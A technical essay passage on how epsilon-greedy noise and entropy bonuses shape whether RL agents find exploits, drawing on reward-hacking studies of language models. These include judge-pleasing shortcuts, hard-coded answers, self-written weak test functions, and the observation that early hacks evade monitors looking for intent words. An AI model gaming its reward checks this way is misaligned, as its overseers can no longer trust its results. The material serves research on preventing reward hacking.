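A purely greedy agent would never take the one-step exploit, but an agent with ε = 0.1 takes it about once in forty attempts. That agent would not find the ten-step exploit in any realistic run, and even a fully random agent finds it only about once in a million attempts. Uniform noise therefore mostly exposes an agent to short exploits. If the intended behaviour is long and exact, the noise does almost nothing to help the agent discover it, so more noise can increase the share of hacking in the early samples.

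A long exploit can still be easy to find if the policy already tends to take most of its steps. Language models are the main example. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection AI, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so uniform noise would pick a given token about once in 152,000 tries and would essentially never write a working exploit. But a pretrained model can write many lines of coherent code in one go, including code that cheats, so the relevant p is the one given by the model's own output distribution.

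Good behaviour is also hard to reinforce if the policy rarely samples it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model to decline questions that it can't answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The initial policy rarely declined, so the developers first fine-tuned it on examples, about two thirds of them refusals to guess, taken from the model family's own answers. They also chose training questions where a group of 16 answers earned mixed rewards, since identical rewards don't show which answers to reinforce. Of the test questions that the model declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% wrongly at high effort before reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards. Designers who know what the intended behaviour looks like can fine-tune the policy on examples of it instead of waiting for noise to produce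 it.

### Shortcuts that please a biased judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most controlled evidence on when real training finds an exploit. In rubric-based training, a second language model, the judge, scores each answer against a written list of criteria. Wang and colleagues planted a known flaw in the judging. One judge scored the answer normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a particular shortcut. The shortcuts were favoured words, a rigid format, a tone of blessing or reassurance, and self-praise.

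They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, with GRPO on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). With four shortcuts on each, that made eight settings. They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the biased score had pulled away from the clean score and the shortcut had become frequent among the highest-scoring answers. Hacking took hold in six of the eight settings, at very different times:

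| Tasks | Shortcut | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the shortcut appears in good answers and in bad ones. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones contained it, the ratio would be (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9) = 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a lower one means the shortcut appears more often in bad answers. Shortcuts with a higher ratio tended to take hold sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task reinforces shortcuts that happen to accompany good answers and does little to reinforce those that accompany bad ones.

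This fits the update formula, because the advantage of an answer with the shortcut depends on both the bonus and the rest of its score. Self-praise appeared mostly in weaker answers, so their lower quality offset part of the bonus.

But the study's test with different bonus sizes weakens the explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated two settings, the format shortcut on VerInstruct and favoured words on HealthBench, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both sizes, the format shortcut had the higher odds ratio, yet its onset came much later (step 316 against 133, and step 262 against 70). Something besides the odds ratio must affect the onset, possibly how easily the model can produce the shortcut. When told to use the format, the model succeeded in only 66% of trials, compared with 100% for the favoured words. Wang and colleagues use that difference to explain why the format spread slowly after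 its onset, but it could also have delayed the onset.

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 brought the onset forward only from step 133 to step 70 for the favoured words and from step 316 to step 262 for the format. Hacking did not appear in two settings, reassuring tone on VerInstruct and rigid format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the behaviour was too rare there for the model to find in the time available, but they haven't tested this with longer runs. If they are right, the judge's flaw was just as exploitable in those settings, and hacking didn't appear only because the model lacked early samples of the behaviour.

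### Loopholes in coding tasks

For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. Some exploits were as simple as putting a certain string in a comment, and the problem descriptions contained hints. The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters under many variations of reinforcement learning, including different hyperparameters and mixtures of exploits. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for hacks. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were buggy programs that a weak checker had let through.

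A follow-up experiment with supervised fine-tuning suggests that the models were limited more by what they tended to try than by what they could do. After training on examples of 13 exploit types, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of 13 new types when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%, so an exploit that a model can carry out on request may still be very rare in its ordinary samples.

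Even smaller Qwen 3 models did learn to hack in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026). In most of these runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but didn't show the function. A model could get full reward by writing its own run_tests() with weak tests. This exploit was probably much more common at the start of training than EleutherAI's, because a programmer who reads that prompt might write such a function without intending to cheat. In a second environment, the exploit was to hard-code the answers to the visible examples.

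Deng and colleagues recorded 325 GRPO runs under 33 training recipes and defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts were hacks. The hacking rate before training did not determine the onset, since a model with a higher initial rate could reach it later than one with a lower rate. From the same starting model, the onset depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem, and it also varied between repeated runs of one recipe. Among programs that passed only the visible examples, clear hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

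Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to as many as 64 could make hacking start earlier. At 16 problems per step, 64 rollouts per problem means 1,024 rollouts per step instead of 256. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of rollouts, the chance of sampling it at least once in a step rises from 23% to 64%. This is compatible with Geodesic's finding that small batches are risky, because large batches keep a run close to its average path, and here that path led to the hack. Deng and colleagues count onset in steps, so a run that hacks in half as many steps with four times the rollouts per step has used twice as many samples.

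Hacking also began earlier when easy problems were presented first than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when correct solutions are rare and the hack has little competition. In the update formula, a low average reward gives the hack a larger advantage.

SimHack is a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking without running the training. For every problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else, draws random samples from them and updates the probabilities. It resembles Geodesic's toy, except that it learns its update rule from real runs and a hack on one problem makes hacks on others more likely. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on a model with 4 billion. The predictions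 were off by 11.3% on average, whereas an estimate from five real runs of the target recipe was off by 23.5%. The team then used the simulator to pick four problem orders, which in real training delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

Those are strong results, but the simulator needs reference runs on the same pool of problems and a detector for the hack. It can help a designer schedule training around a known loophole that is hard to fix, but it can't predict when a policy will start using an exploit that never appeared in the reference runs.

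### Estimating the chance before hacks appear

In a later report, EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of exploits too rare to see in ordinary samples. It used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more frequent and then corrects the estimate for that change. The researchers gave the model the opening words of a chain of reasoning that leans towards an exploit, let the model finish, and recorded whether it hacked. They weighted each hack by the probability that the model would have written that opening itself, divided by the probability that the source of the openings would have written it. If the model writes an opening with probability 10⁻⁶ and the source writes it with probability 10⁻², each hack has a weight of 10⁻⁴.

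The openings came from a copy of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned on exploits without any reasoning. They tracked the estimate while fine-tuning GPT-OSS 20B on a different set of exploits, and compared it with the rate they found by sampling many ordinary answers:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
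| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimate was between 100 and 100,000 times too low. At checkpoint 1, it was 0.003 exploits per million samples, while the measured rate was 290 per million. Anyone relying on the estimate would have judged a run safe when it was certain to sample the exploit. At checkpoint 100, the estimate was above 1, which is impossible for a probability and shows how noisy the method is.

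The estimates are low because the openings all contain reasoning about cheating, while most early exploits came from reasoning that didn't mention it. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploiting answers contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. The first hacks looked accidental, and deliberate ones came later. A monitor that checks the model's reasoning for signs of intent could therefore miss the samples that start the reward hacking.

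The trend in the estimate was more useful than its level. Its slope over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases where an exploit type's rate later passed 10% from the ten where it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models that had not trained on exploits, so the task was mostly to recognise which model had. EleutherAI also used only supervised fine-tuning, and whether the trend predicts hacking during a reinforcement-learning run remains untested.

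Ordinary sampling gives a cruder but safer estimate of an exploit's rate. If n independent samples from the starting policy contain no exploit, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean samples put it below about 0.1%. But the SimHack runs averaged about 59,000 rollouts each, so an exploit with a constant rate of 0.1% would still appear about 59 times per run. For fewer than one expected appearance, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 59,000. Confirming that would take about 180,000 clean samples, three times the number of rollouts in the run itself.

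## Setting epsilon and its schedule

Epsilon changes how often the agent samples each behaviour. With some algorithms it also changes which behaviour is best to learn, because a path that gives a high return when the agent follows it exactly may give a low one when one action in ten is random. The epsilon at which the best path changes can be calculated on a small grid.

### The cliff

Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking grid has 4 rows and 12 columns in the code printed in *Numerical Computing with Python*. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 steps, the route one row higher takes 15, and the route along the top row takes 17.

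Without noise, the edge is the best route by two steps. Under epsilon-greedy exploration with four actions, each of the ten cells above the cliff carries a chance of ε/4 that the agent steps down. A fall costs 100 plus the progress lost, which averages 6.5 steps, so to first order the falls cost the edge route

10 × (ε/4) × 106.5 = 266ε.

From the second row, a fall takes two bad moves, so this expected loss almost disappears. The edge route is better only when 266ε is less than 2, which means ε below 0.0075. Including the other slips (bumping into walls, stepping backwards, and stepping right from the start cell, which is a fall on any route) raises the threshold only to 0.0077, or about one random action in 130.

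| Route | Average cost, ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | 16.0 | over 40 |
| One row higher | 15 | 15.5 | about 20 |

The top row is worth its extra steps only with far more noise. Falls from the second row lower the expected return by roughly 10 × (ε/4)² × 106.5 = 67ε², so the top row becomes the better route somewhere between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

None of this is reward hacking. The reward is correct, and the edge really is the best route for an agent that never slips. The cliff models a narrow path with a high reward, which could be an exploit or the intended behaviour. In general, if the narrow path earns g more than the safe one, has n exposed steps, and one of A actions at each of them loses L, noise makes it unprofitable at about

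ε = gA/(nL).

An exploit that scored 20 more than the intended behaviour, instead of 2 more, would still score higher under about ten times as much noise. If the intended behaviour runs along the ledge and the exploit crosses the open ground behind it, the same noise pushes the agent towards the exploit.

### Sarsa, Q-learning and the agent's own noise

Because Sarsa's ratings include the agent's own noise and Q-learning's don't, only Sarsa allows for slips off the cliff. Q-learning changes its rating Q of action a in situation s by

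Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)],

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions b available there. Sarsa replaces the maximum with Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the agent's actual next action. If a′ is a random step off the cliff, the −100 lowers the rating of the edge.

With ε = 0.1, Q-learning learns the edge route and regularly falls off the edge while training. Sarsa learns a longer, safer route and collects more reward during training, although its route is worse for an agent without noise. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both learn the edge route. A designer who relies on noise to keep an agent away from a narrow exploit therefore loses that protection when ε decays.

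Leike and colleagues found the same split with neural networks. In Whisky and Gold, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin and loses 1 point per step. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky, which gives it 5 points but raises its exploration rate from 0.2 to 0.9. At 0.9, it makes its preferred move with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325 and each other move with probability 0.225. It therefore advances 0.1 cells per step on average along a corridor, compared with 0.8 before drinking. Each cell takes ten steps instead of 1.25, so the extra steps for a single cell lose more points than the whisky gives.

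Rainbow DQN, which uses the Q-learning update, drank the whisky. It rated the position after the flask as if it would walk straight to the gold from there. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow the Sarsa update instead, it learned to walk around the flask. Drinking the whisky isn't a reward hack, since an agent that drinks it earns less than one that avoids it.

Rainbow normally uses a three-step return, which adds up the rewards of three actions the agent took, including random ones, before it uses the best rating. Leike and colleagues switched this off because the three-step agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. An agent may therefore already be partly sensitive to its own noise even if its designer thinks of it as Q-learning.

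In Friend and Foe, the agent chooses between two boxes. In one of the rooms, an adversary predicts the agent's choice from past episodes and puts the reward in the other box, so the agent has to randomise. Rainbow's only source of randomness is ε, and it learned to use it by repeatedly walking up into a wall until a random action moved it left or right.

That worked reasonably well early in training, but Leike and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over 900,000 of the million training steps, and by the end the strategy worked poorly. With four actions, the chance of a sideways move is ε/2 per step, so the average wait for one is 10 steps at ε = 0.2 and 200 steps at ε = 0.01, while an episode lasts at most 100. A2C, which learns a random policy directly, solved every room almost optimally. Again, the agent gained nothing the designer didn't want it to have. It had learned a behaviour that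 depended on a high ε, and the schedule then lowered ε.

### Three schedules for Atari games

The best-known schedules come from agents that play Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which computes Q-learning's ratings with a neural network. Its ε fell linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed at 0.1 for the other nine million, so about 14.5% of the agent's choices over the whole run were random.

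Starting epsilon high keeps the agent from relying too much on an untrained network. Mnih and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which an agent that rates moving left as the best action gets most of its data from the left-hand side, and learning can get stuck in a poor local minimum. Their main defence was a replay memory, which mixes recent experience with older experience, but random actions also bring in data from the neglected side. Because epsilon never falls below 0.1, every action keeps appearing in the data.

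*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) sets ε to zero in the full agent, which explores through noise in its network weights instead. In the versions without that noise, ε falls to 0.01 within 250,000 frames, compared with the 4 million frames the paper gives for DQN. A fast decay guards against a different failure, in which random actions keep interrupting the agent before it gets far into the game. The chance of making 100 decisions in a row without a random one is about 1 in 38,000 with ε = 0.1 and 37% with ε = 0.01.

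Ape-X avoids choosing between the two. Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, ran 360 actors, copies of the agent that each play their own copy of the game and send their experience to a shared memory. Actor i, counting from 0 to N − 1, keeps a constant

ε = 0.4^(1 + 7i/(N − 1)).

The noisiest actor has ε = 0.4, an actor in the middle of the ordering has about 0.016, and the greediest has 0.0007. Across all actors, about 6% of actions are random on average. Horgan and colleagues explain that the low values let actors get deeper into the environment and the high values prevent over-specialisation. Since each actor's ε stays fixed, exploration can't end too early, and some actors always play almost greedily.

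| Agent | Epsilon | Decay |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2013) | 1 to 0.1 | Linear, over 1 million of 10 million frames |
| Rainbow without noisy weights | down to 0.01 | Over 250,000 frames |
| Rainbow | 0 | None |
| Ape-X | 0.4 to 0.0007, by actor | None |

Ape-X's scores rose steadily as Horgan and colleagues increased the number of actors from 8 to 256, although the number of learning updates stayed the same. They suggest that many actors with different amounts of noise help the agent escape local optima. The evidence for the spread of epsilons in particular is weaker, because replacing the full range with six fixed values made the results only slightly worse. Using eight copies of the data from 32 actors did not work as well as using 256 real actors, which suggests that most of the benefit came from more varied experience.

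Ape-X actors share a replay memory, and surprising experiences are replayed from it more often than ordinary ones, so a discovery by one actor quickly reaches the network that all of them use. Horgan and colleagues count this as a strength, but the mechanism would work just as well for a reward-hacking exploit that a single noisy actor found by chance.

### Lowering epsilon too soon, or never

Suppose an agent has four actions, and the intended behaviour requires three specific actions that it does not currently prefer. The agent is then a thousand times less likely to sample the behaviour at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 1. If it has one opportunity per episode and ε falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 over 1,000 episodes, it will sample the behaviour 4.3 times on average, with about a 99% chance of sampling it at least once. If the decay takes only 100 episodes, that chance is 35%, and an agent that misses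 the behaviour during the decay will typically need tens of thousands more episodes to sample it.

With epsilon at its floor, the agent still tries a one-step exploit about once in 40 episodes, so it will almost certainly find the exploit under either schedule. A short decay therefore tends to remove the intended behaviour from the data but not the exploit. A longer decay would help the agent learn the intended behaviour only if the exploit earns less reward.

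ε can decay much faster than the designer realises. *Investigation of Automated Design of Quantum Circuits for Imaginary Time Evolution Methods* (2026) discusses the common rule ε = Γᵗ, where Γ is slightly below 1 and t counts every step since the start of training. With Γ = 0.999, the agent takes only about 1,000 random actions, however long it trains. On the circuit-design task, this rule ended exploration too early, and the agent tried few new circuits late in training. To fix this, the paper makes ε depend on the episode number and the step within the episode instead of the total step count.

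The opposite mistake is never to lower ε. *Reinforcement Learning and Video Games* (2019) tested several settings on T-rex Runner, a game with two actions. Every setting that lowered ε from 0.1 gave acceptable results, and only a constant 0.1 failed. With two actions, a constant 0.1 means that the agent takes the wrong one on 5% of its decisions, however long it trains. This is one tuning experiment on one game, but it fits the cliff calculation. Constant noise makes any task that punishes single slips look worse than it is, and a Sarsa-like agent may learn to avoid that task.

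Between these extremes, published comparisons give little guidance. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) found that schedules with a rapid early drop did better than linear ones, but the results varied a lot between runs, and the paper concludes that the best schedule depends heavily on the task. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) lowered ε from 1 to 0.05 over 90%, 95%, 98% or 99% of training and found differences no larger than those between random seeds. However, the four schedules were similar, and agents acted randomly about half the time under all of them. The paper suggests that slower decay helps when there are 1,024 joint actions instead of 64, which is plausible, but the differences are too small to establish it.

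### When simple random actions are enough

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives conditions under which Sarsa converges to the optimal policy. The agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often, its policy must become greedy in the limit, and its learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. Setting ε to c/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the situation and c is a constant below 1, meets the first two conditions, because 1/n goes to zero but its sum grows without limit. The rule ε = Γᵗ fails the first condition because its sum is finite. A schedule that keeps ε above a fixed positive value fails the second, so Sarsa can at best learn the policy that does best with that much noise. Q-learning needs only the first and third conditions.

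These results hold for agents that store a separate rating for every situation and action, not for agents that use neural networks. When an exploit earns the most proxy reward, the results guarantee that the agent eventually learns it.

"Infinitely often" is no help to someone with a fixed budget. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, asked how long epsilon-greedy exploration takes and found that the answer depends on a quantity they call the myopic exploration gap. Suppose the agent's greedy policy is π. For problems small enough to list every situation, its gap is

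α = the largest value of (J(π′) − J(π)) / √c,

over all alternative policies π′ and numbers c ≥ 1, provided that the exploring agent takes every action in every situation at least 1/c times as often as π′ and π do. The numerator is how much better the alternative is, and c measures how rarely the noise reaches it. The number of episodes in which the agent keeps using poor policies grows at most as 1/α², multiplied by factors for the length of the episode and the complexity of the problem. Dann and colleagues also constructed problems where it really does take about that long.

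The alternative only has to be a better policy, not the best one. Epsilon-greedy exploration is therefore efficient when every poor policy has a better one a few actions away, so the agent can improve in short stages. Dann and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where the agent must take 13 exact steps to a goal. With four actions, ε = 0.1 and a reward only at the goal, many poor policies have a 1/α² of about 3 × 10²¹. Adding a small reward every two steps along the way reduces this to at most about 1.1 million. The actual numbers of episodes are larger because of the other factors, so the ratio between the two figures matters more than either one.

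In a third version of the grid, the breadcrumbs lead away from the goal into a corner. The gap is large while the agent is collecting breadcrumbs, then falls to the tiny value it had in the first version once the agent has them all. The agent quickly learns to go to the corner and would need an extremely large number of episodes to learn to leave it. Designers who add intermediate rewards should worry about this local optimum most, because the right policy still earns the highest return, so checking the optimum would reveal nothing wrong. Potential-based shaping, which leaves the total return of every policy unchanged, doesn't change the gap. Dann and colleagues attribute its practical benefits to its effect on the agent's initial ratings.

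The gap, α, does not distinguish exploits from intended improvements. If an exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour and is only one or two actions away, α is large and epsilon-greedy exploration will find the exploit quickly. A designer would like a large gap at every policy that falls short of the intended behaviour and a small gap at the intended behaviour. Placing intermediate rewards closer together helps with the first goal. Removing exploits near the intended behaviour helps with the second, and may be a better use of effort than removing remote ones. However, a small gap doesn't guarantee safety, because the matching lower bound covers specially constructed problems, and the agent may find an exploit much faster in others.

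The theory also gives a rule for choosing ε. Random actions reduce reward in proportion to ε, but a larger ε shortens the time spent on poor policies. For breadcrumbs B steps apart, Dann and colleagues balance these effects by setting ε proportional to 1/T^(1/(B+1)), where T is the number of episodes. A run a thousand times longer should therefore use a tenth of the noise when B = 2 and about a third when B = 5. The rule applies to a constant ε chosen in advance, and they leave decreasing schedules to future work.

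### Choosing the numbers

An agent with untrained value estimates should normally start at ε = 1, because those estimates don't yet indicate which actions are better. A lower start makes sense if the agent already has useful estimates, or if random actions end every episode immediately.

The length of the decay should follow from what the agent has to find. Let m be the number of exact, currently unpreferred actions between the agent and the next reward on the way to the intended behaviour, with A actions available. Averaged over a linear decay from 1 to near zero, the chance per episode is 1/((m + 1)Aᵐ), so a 95% chance of at least one sample takes about

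3(m + 1)Aᵐ episodes.

For m = 3 and A = 4, the formula gives 768 episodes. One sample is rarely enough to learn from, so a decay several times longer is sensible. For m = 10 it gives 35 million episodes, which no schedule will fix, so the designer has to supply demonstrations, add intermediate rewards or use a different kind of exploration. Repeating the calculation for each known exploit shows which behaviour the agent is likely to find first.

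Copied schedules often fail because of these differences between tasks. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) used decays of 1,000 steps for simple control problems, 100,000 for small grid tasks and a million for Atari. Copied schedules can also go wrong when their units are misread. Atari agents usually repeat each action for four frames, so 4 million frames are only a million decisions. For a decay that multiplies ε by a constant d at each update, *Reinforcement learning to design near-perfect acoustic absorbers* (2026) gives the number of updates from the starting value to the floor as log(floor/start)/log d. With d = 0.995, going from 1 to 0.05 takes about 598 updates. That is a reasonable schedule if the updates happen once per episode, but if they happen at every step, exploration may be nearly over after six episodes of 100 steps.

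How low to set the floor on ε depends on the longest stretch that the intended behaviour must complete without a random action. If that stretch is n decisions long, the agent gets through it without one with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For n = 100, a floor of 0.01 gives a 37% chance and a floor of 0.001 gives 90%. With Sarsa or multi-step returns, the designer should also compare the floor with the threshold gA/(nL), since a floor above it can teach the agent to avoid the intended path. If different parts of the task call for different floors and the designer can run many copies of the agent, giving the copies a spread of constant ε values, as Ape-X does, avoids having to choose a single floor.

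The designer should evaluate the policy at both the training value of ε and ε = 0, recording proxy reward and, where possible, true reward. Published scores often use only one noise level, which differs between papers. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) tested at ε = 0.05, *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* at 0.001, and Horgan and colleagues at 0.00164. On the cliff, the edge route scores 2 points higher than the second row at ε = 0 but more than 20 points lower at ε = 0.1, so either test alone would give a misleading ranking.

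If the score rises sharply when the designer turns off the noise, the policy depends on a precise sequence of actions that the noise was disrupting, and the designer should check what that sequence does. If proxy reward rises while true reward falls, the noise was interfering with an exploit, and the agent will use it more effectively once deployed without noise. A sharp drop in score suggests that the policy depends on the noise, as in Friend and Foe, where the agent at ε = 0 would walk into the wall until the episode ended.

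## Setting the entropy bonus

Unlike epsilon-greedy noise, an entropy bonus makes the policy give up reward only where the gain in entropy, weighted by τ, exceeds the loss. If τ is large enough, spreading probability over a hundred decent actions scores higher than always taking one excellent action. This suggests that the bonus could protect against narrow exploits, and a small example shows how much.

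### Reward and size

In a one-step problem with an entropy bonus, training maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − τ Σ π(a) log π(a).

Moving a little probability from action a to action b changes this total in proportion to

[r(b) − τ log π(b)] − [r(a) − τ log π(a)].

At the optimum no such move helps, so r(a) − τ log π(a) has the same value c for every action. Solving for the probability gives

π(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ exp(r(b)/τ),

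which is the softmax policy that Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) give in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*. The constant c equals τ log Σ exp(r(b)/τ), and it is also the highest total that any policy can reach.

Suppose n actions all earn the same reward r. Together they have the weight n exp(r/τ), which equals exp((r + τ log n)/τ). The group therefore gets the same probability as a single action with a reward of r + τ log n. Two groups of different sizes are equally likely when

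τ = reward gap / log(size ratio).

Suppose one exploit has a reward of 1.0, 100 intended actions have a reward of 0.8 each, and 900 useless actions have a reward of 0. The exploit is as likely as all the intended actions together at a temperature of τ = 0.2/log 100 ≈ 0.043, and more likely at lower temperatures.

| τ | Exploit | Intended actions | Useless actions | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
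| 0.02 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 92.9% | 0.3% | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 35.3% | 64.2% | 0.29 |

The useful range of τ is from 0.043 to 0.36, where the intended actions have the largest share. Above τ = 0.8/log 9 = 0.36, the useless actions overtake them because there are nine times as many. The intended actions' share peaks at about 94% near τ = 0.12. The exploit still gets about 5% there, so the bonus limits the exploit without removing it.

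In the table, average proxy reward falls with each increase in τ, while the share of intended actions rises and then falls. A designer who tunes τ for the highest proxy reward will therefore choose the lowest temperature and get the exploit.

The range would vanish if the exploit's reward were more than about 2.5, because the exploit would overtake the intended actions at every temperature below 0.36 and the useless actions would overtake them above it. Multiple versions of the exploit also narrow the range. With 50 equally good versions instead of one, the lower end rises from 0.043 to 0.2/log 2 = 0.29.

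All of this assumes that the exploit is narrow. The entropy bonus favours large groups of actions, whether or not the designer intended them. If the single action with reward 1.0 were the intended one and the 100 actions with reward 0.8 were exploits, a temperature of 0.1 would give the exploits 93% of the probability.

At τ = 0.1, the exploit has a probability of 6.9% and each intended action has a probability of 0.93%, so the exploit is still the most probable single action. This is true at every temperature, because actions with higher reward always get higher probability under the formula. Someone who trains with τ = 0.1 and then deploys the policy greedily will therefore get the exploit every time.

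### Longer tasks

In a task with many steps, the entropy bonus favours behaviours that can be carried out through many different complete runs. In an environment without randomness or discounting, the best policy under the bonus gives each run a probability proportional to exp(return/τ). If the intended behaviour leaves two equally good choices at each of 20 steps, it covers about a million runs. An exploit that needs one exact sequence covers only one, so a τ above about 0.072 makes the intended behaviour more likely overall, even if the exploit's return is higher by 1. The number of useless runs also grows with the number of steps, so the upper end of the usable range of τ may fall too.

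The bonus also rewards the agent for taking longer. In the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, each step gives a reward of −1, and a uniformly random choice among four actions has an entropy of log 4 ≈ 1.39. If τ is above 0.72, the bonus for an extra step of random wandering can exceed the step penalty. A bonus added to prevent an exploit would then create a new one, in which the agent gains reward by putting off the goal.

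Cen and colleagues show that with A actions, discount factor γ and bonus weight τ, the policy that is optimal under the bonus loses at most τ log A/(1 − γ) in ordinary return. With four actions, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 13.9, where rewards between 0 and 1 allow a return of up to 100. To finish within ε of the best return, they set τ to (1 − γ)ε/(4 log A), which is 0.0018 in this example for ε = 1. That is good advice if the reward is right, but a designer who wants the bonus to suppress an exploit needs a τ large enough that the policy gives up the exploit's extra reward.

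### How entropy changes the search

So far the calculation has assumed that training reaches the best policy for the chosen τ, but the bonus also affects whether it does. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested this in a 5×5 gridworld where the agent starts in one corner. Going right leads to a reward in another corner, and going down leads to a larger reward in a different one. Heading for either reward is a local optimum. The researchers calculated the gradient exactly from the rules of the environment, so the agent could not miss a reward because of sampling noise.

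Without an entropy bonus, about 25% of runs from random starting points ended at the worse reward. With a bonus that decayed during training, none did. The bonus must have helped by changing the shape of the objective, because the gradients were exact and so better sampling can't explain the improvement.

Ahmed and colleagues examined the objective's shape by moving the parameters a short way in random directions and measuring the objective at each point. The objective was almost flat around the worse solution, and no sampled direction increased it. The straight line from there to the better solution crossed a valley of poor policies. When they added the entropy bonus, many directions from the worse solution increased the objective. Mixing random actions into the policies along the line could turn the valley into a smooth path, which in some cases rose all the way to the better solution.

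If the larger reward were an exploit, about 75% of runs would have found it without the bonus and all of them with it. Because the bonus decayed, nothing made the exploit less attractive at the end of training.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained Gaussian policies on three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. These policies draw each action from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The researchers fixed σ directly instead of using an entropy bonus, then tested the trained policies with σ = 0. On Hopper and Walker2d, the policies trained with more noise finished with 2 to 8 times the reward of those trained with σ = 0.1. The best learning rate was ten times larger at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1, apparently because the curvature of the objective varied less. On HalfCheetah, all noise levels ended with similar rewards.

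Around one poor Hopper solution, the objective without noise (σ = 0) curved downwards in about 84% of the sampled directions, as expected near a local optimum. With σ = 1, nearly all of that curvature was within measurement error, and the objective rose steadily along a straight line to a better solution. Other pairs of solutions had no such path, and where one exists the optimiser still has to find it. Each setting had only five random seeds. The policies were linear with hundreds of parameters, so the results may not carry over to large networks.

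### Two effects of the bonus

Using exact gradients isolates entropy's effect on the objective, but real agents estimate gradients from samples, and entropy changes those estimates too. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) studies the two effects separately.

For the first, they used a car in a landscape with two valleys. The car starts at rest in the shallower one, and its reward grows with its depth. Its policy has two adjustable numbers, so they could plot the whole objective. The global optimum drives over the hill into the deeper valley for a return of 71.8, and a local optimum has a return of 62.2. Bolland and colleagues compared a bonus for the entropy of the actions with a bonus for the entropy of the positions that the car visits:

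| Bonus | Weight | Optima | Return at the best point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 71.8 |
| Action entropy | 0.1 | 2 | 69.1 |
| Action entropy | 0.5 | 1 | 64.1 |
| Position entropy | 0.1 | 1 | 71.7 |

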